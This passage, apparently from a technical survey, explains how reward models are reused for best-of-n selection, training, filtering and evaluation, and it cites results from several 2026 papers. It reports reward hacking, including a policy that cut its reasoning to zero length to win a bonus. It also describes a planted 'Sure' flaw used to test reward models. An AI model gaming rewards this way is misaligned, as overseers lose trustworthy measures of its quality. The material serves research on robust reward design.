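- An average is steadier but sensitive to extremes. If the top sample for prompt 1 had scored 12 instead of 2.2, the new response would have gone from +0.5 to −1.5.
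- A quantile would still be 0.8 in that case. It removes differences of scale and shape as well as offsets, but also any information about how much better one response is than another.

Balashankar and colleagues estimate quantiles from 100 responses per prompt. Their error bound implies that, for any one prompt, all the estimates are within 0.14 of the true values with 95% probability. Sampling and scoring the responses took about 29% of total training time, but is needed only once. The cap on the score limits reward hacking, but as the policy improves, more of its responses beat all 100 samples and receive the same score.

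To train a policy for best-of-n, they transform the quantile u again. For best-of-4 they use e^(10u), so a rise from 0.9 to 1.0 counts 55 times as much as a rise from 0.5 to 0.6. Best-of-4 usually discards a middling response, so improving one helps little. For safety they give more weight to improvements at low quantiles, because an attacker may sample many responses and use the worst.

This raised best-of-4 win rates by up to 3% for helpfulness and 8% for summaries, compared with the best alternative method. The improvement was up to 5% against an attacker who takes the worst of four responses. These gains may be overestimated, because the evaluator was a larger reward model from the same family, trained on the same datasets. It agreed with human labels about 77% of the time.

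The team also report that calibration makes a reward model less sensitive to a planted flaw. They added "Sure" to the start of the preferred responses in the training data, then tested on pairs where only the worse response began that way. The calibrated models were more accurate. This improvement is hard to attribute to quantiles alone, since an exact quantile never reverses the order of two responses to the same prompt.

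### Adding information about absolute quality

A difference between scores doesn't show whether a response is good, so fixed cut-offs and pass rates need labels for single responses. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's best filters were trained on human ratings, but collecting those costs money. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) infer ratings from ordinary conversations, using the user's next message as a sign of how good the previous answer was.

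The reward model WildReward was trained on data from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. A language model sorted users' follow-up messages into five levels of satisfaction, and the researchers discarded most of those in the unclear middle level. This left 186,000 responses with labels from 1 (rejected) to 4 (clearly satisfied). WildReward estimates the probabilities that a response's label is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and its score is 1 plus their sum. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 give a score of 2.7.

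This method, *ordinal regression*, does not assume during training that the levels are equally spaced, but the final sum still treats them that way. The difference between two systems' average scores therefore depends on that assumption.

On 948 held-out responses to different prompts, WildReward separated satisfied from dissatisfied users much better than reward models trained on preference pairs did. The test favours WildReward, because the test labels came from the same source as its training data and were sorted in much the same way. Results on standard pairwise benchmarks were mixed. The larger version scored 86.0 on RewardBench, where most of its rivals scored above 89. It did better on the hardest part of RM-Bench, scoring 69.7 when no rival scored above 62.8.

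Peng and colleagues also used WildReward to label the best and worst of eight fresh responses per prompt during DPO training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when ArmoRM chose the pairs. The average reached only 58.6 with pairs chosen in advance from four responses. The team did not test WildReward as a reinforcement learning reward because of the compute required.

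User feedback also introduces errors. People complain when a chatbot correctly refuses a dangerous request, and the team had to correct 572 such labels. These corrections affected only about 0.3% of the data, but without them WildReward's accuracy on requests that called for a refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. Single ratings also depend on how harsh or generous the rater is, which matters little in a pairwise comparison because the same person judges both responses.

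### Training one judge on rankings and ratings

A judge can learn to score responses and to choose between them at the same time. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that the Indian company Gnani.AI trained for an experimental branch of its language model. The judge reads two responses, reasons about them, gives each a helpfulness score and then picks a winner. During training it received 4 points for picking the right winner and lost points in proportion to the errors in its scores. It lost another half point if the scores contradicted its choice, and 8 points if its verdict was unreadable.

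The ratings helped the judge keep learning. In 78% of training groups, every sampled verdict named the same winner, so a reward based only on the winner would have provided no signal. The judge scored 90.8 on RM-Bench, compared with 87.3 for a judge about nine times its size. Another language model labelled most of its training pairs, and the team have not checked the judge against human preferences in Indian languages.

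Training the policy against this judge raised its coding score by 13.2 points and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam benchmark, by 8.8. But the training also made the policy worse at some tasks, in ways that no pairwise benchmark would have predicted. On questions answered by copying a few words from a passage, the policy started putting the answer in a sentence and lost 24 to 38 points. On translation into English, the share of output in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%.

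The judge's input excluded the policy's private reasoning, so the team added a bonus for short reasoning. The reasoning's average length then fell from 6,020 characters to zero, while the judge's score went up. The team replaced the bonus with a penalty that applies only above a generous length limit.

Raj and colleagues recovered 81% of the losses by training the damaged policy to imitate its earlier version. This kept all of the MMLU-Pro gain and about three-quarters of the coding gain, but lowered some scores that had needed no repair. A judge with both rankings and ratings can order responses and indicate how good each one is, but neither protects behaviour that its labels didn't cover. The team used the judge only for training, so it is still unknown whether its ratings would make a good data filter.

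Absolute scoring also takes less computation than comparison, since n responses need only n judgements. *J1* reports that pairwise labels alone can train a judge to score one response at a time, which reduces the effect of the order in which responses appear. However, Aggarwal and colleagues found that single scores made a weaker training reward than comparisons. On the hard prompts of a chat benchmark, the policy's win rate was 6.4% before training, 5.3% after training on single scores, 8.5% after training on comparisons of every pair, and 10.1% after training on comparisons of every group of three. Raj and colleagues cut the number of comparisons for a group of 16 responses from 120 to 16 by arranging the responses in a ring and comparing only neighbours.

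### Using estimates of uncertainty

If a scorer also estimates its own uncertainty, a developer can lower the scores it is unsure about. Suppose response A scores 3.0 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and response B scores 2.4 with a standard deviation of 0.3. Subtracting one standard deviation gives 1.5 for A and 2.1 for B, so best-of-2 picks B instead of A. The developer can also use the uncertainty estimate to lower the training reward for unfamiliar text, or to decide which examples a person should review. However, this correction also rejects good responses that are unusual.

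The gap between WildReward's scores for two responses is a useful sign of confidence. On one benchmark, keeping only the pairs with a gap above 0.2, about half of the total, raised accuracy to 87%. After rescaling, the predicted accuracy differed from the actual accuracy by 2.8 points on average, compared with 8.8 for ArmoRM. Both results come from pairs in a fixed test set, so they provide little evidence about text that a policy produces during training.

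Another common approach is to train several scorers and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. This misses any error that they share. If five scorers all add half a point for every extra 100 words, they agree perfectly about a long, padded answer. Averaging has the same limit. If each scorer's error has a variance of 1 and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of K scorers has an error variance of

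ρ + (1 − ρ)/K

If the correlation between scorers' errors is ρ = 0.5, averaging five scorers reduces the error variance from 1 to 0.6, and adding more can't reduce it below 0.5. Lowering ρ therefore matters more than adding a sixth scorer, and lowering it requires training the scorers on different labels, not just with different random seeds.

### Separate, held-out and refreshed scorers

One scorer can't meet every requirement, because some of them conflict. Malik and colleagues got their best PPO results when the reward model and the policy came from the same base model, but an evaluator from the policy's own family tends to overrate the policy's outputs. A developer who follows both findings needs one scorer for training and another for evaluation.

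Evaluation is also the cheapest job to give its own scorer. A training run of 1,000 steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt, needs 256,000 scores, while evaluating the result on 1,000 prompts needs 1,000. A judge that costs 50 times as much per response would therefore add about 20% to the cost of scoring if the developer used it only for evaluation. The developer also has to avoid using the judge for selection. Some translation developers put all their good metrics into an ensemble for selecting outputs and had none left for evaluation.

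A developer with only one set of preference labels could split it, using half to train the reward model and half to train a separate evaluator. Under a formula that Aouad and colleagues propose, cutting 100,000 comparisons to 50,000 lowers the largest possible gain in true quality by only about 3%. The two scorers would differ in their random errors but still share whatever the annotators got wrong, so a few hundred labels from different people may be more useful for evaluation than the other 50,000.

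Separate scorers are less clearly worthwhile for the other jobs. A developer who can check that one scorer works for both training and best-of-n may gain little from a second. A second scorer, trained on ratings, makes more sense for a pooled filter. If ratings are scarce, the developer can use the pairwise scorer to choose responses within each prompt and use the ratings only to decide how many to keep from each.

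Refreshing the scorer addresses a different problem, which is that the policy's text keeps changing. R-AIRL refreshes its scorer continuously, while Aggarwal and colleagues needed 18,774 labelled solutions to fit a judge to their policy before training. Labels from a language model make this affordable, but they pass on that model's mistakes. A refreshed scorer also has a new scale. If a policy scores 1.2 under January's scorer and 1.6 under March's, the rise may come entirely from the change in scale. The developer therefore has to keep the old responses, rescore them, and reset any cut-off.

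### What to test before each reuse

Each new job needs its own test, with the kind of responses the scorer will score in that job and a measure of success specific to it. That measure should come from people or checks that had no part in training the scorer.

| New job | What to measure | On whose responses | Against what standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Quality of the selected response at each n up to the planned one | The policy that users will get | Human comparisons or checked answers |
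| Training reward | Quality at several points in a trial run, including on tasks the score may ignore | The policy, sampled again each time | Checked answers, or an unrelated judge plus some human ratings |
| Filter within each prompt | How often the chosen response is better than the rejected one | The model that writes the training data | Human comparisons |
| Filter across prompts | Average quality and mix of topics, compared with a random set of the same size | The whole pool | Human ratings of single responses |
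| Evaluation metric | Whether it gets the order of the systems and the size of the gaps right | Every system in the comparison, after any selection | Blind human ratings |

Most of these tests cost far less than a new preference dataset. For best-of-16, the scorer ranks 16 responses, but people only have to compare the winner with a randomly chosen one. One comparison for each of 400 prompts gives the win rate to within about 5 percentage points, and getting to within 3 points takes about 1,100 comparisons. The trial training run is the expensive test, but a ranking test can't replace it, as the dense version of R-AIRL shows.

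The test also has to match the conditions in which the judge will be used. Raj and colleagues' judge scored 88.3 on one benchmark, but 83.7 when each verdict was limited to 4,096 tokens, because it sometimes reached the limit before naming a winner. A developer who tests a judge with a generous limit and then lowers it to save money will get worse performance than the test showed.

A scorer's test result also stops applying when the pipeline changes the responses being scored. If a scorer passes the best-of-n test on the starting policy and then serves as the reward for training that policy, the developer has to repeat the test on the trained policy, because its responses now include whatever the scorer overrated.
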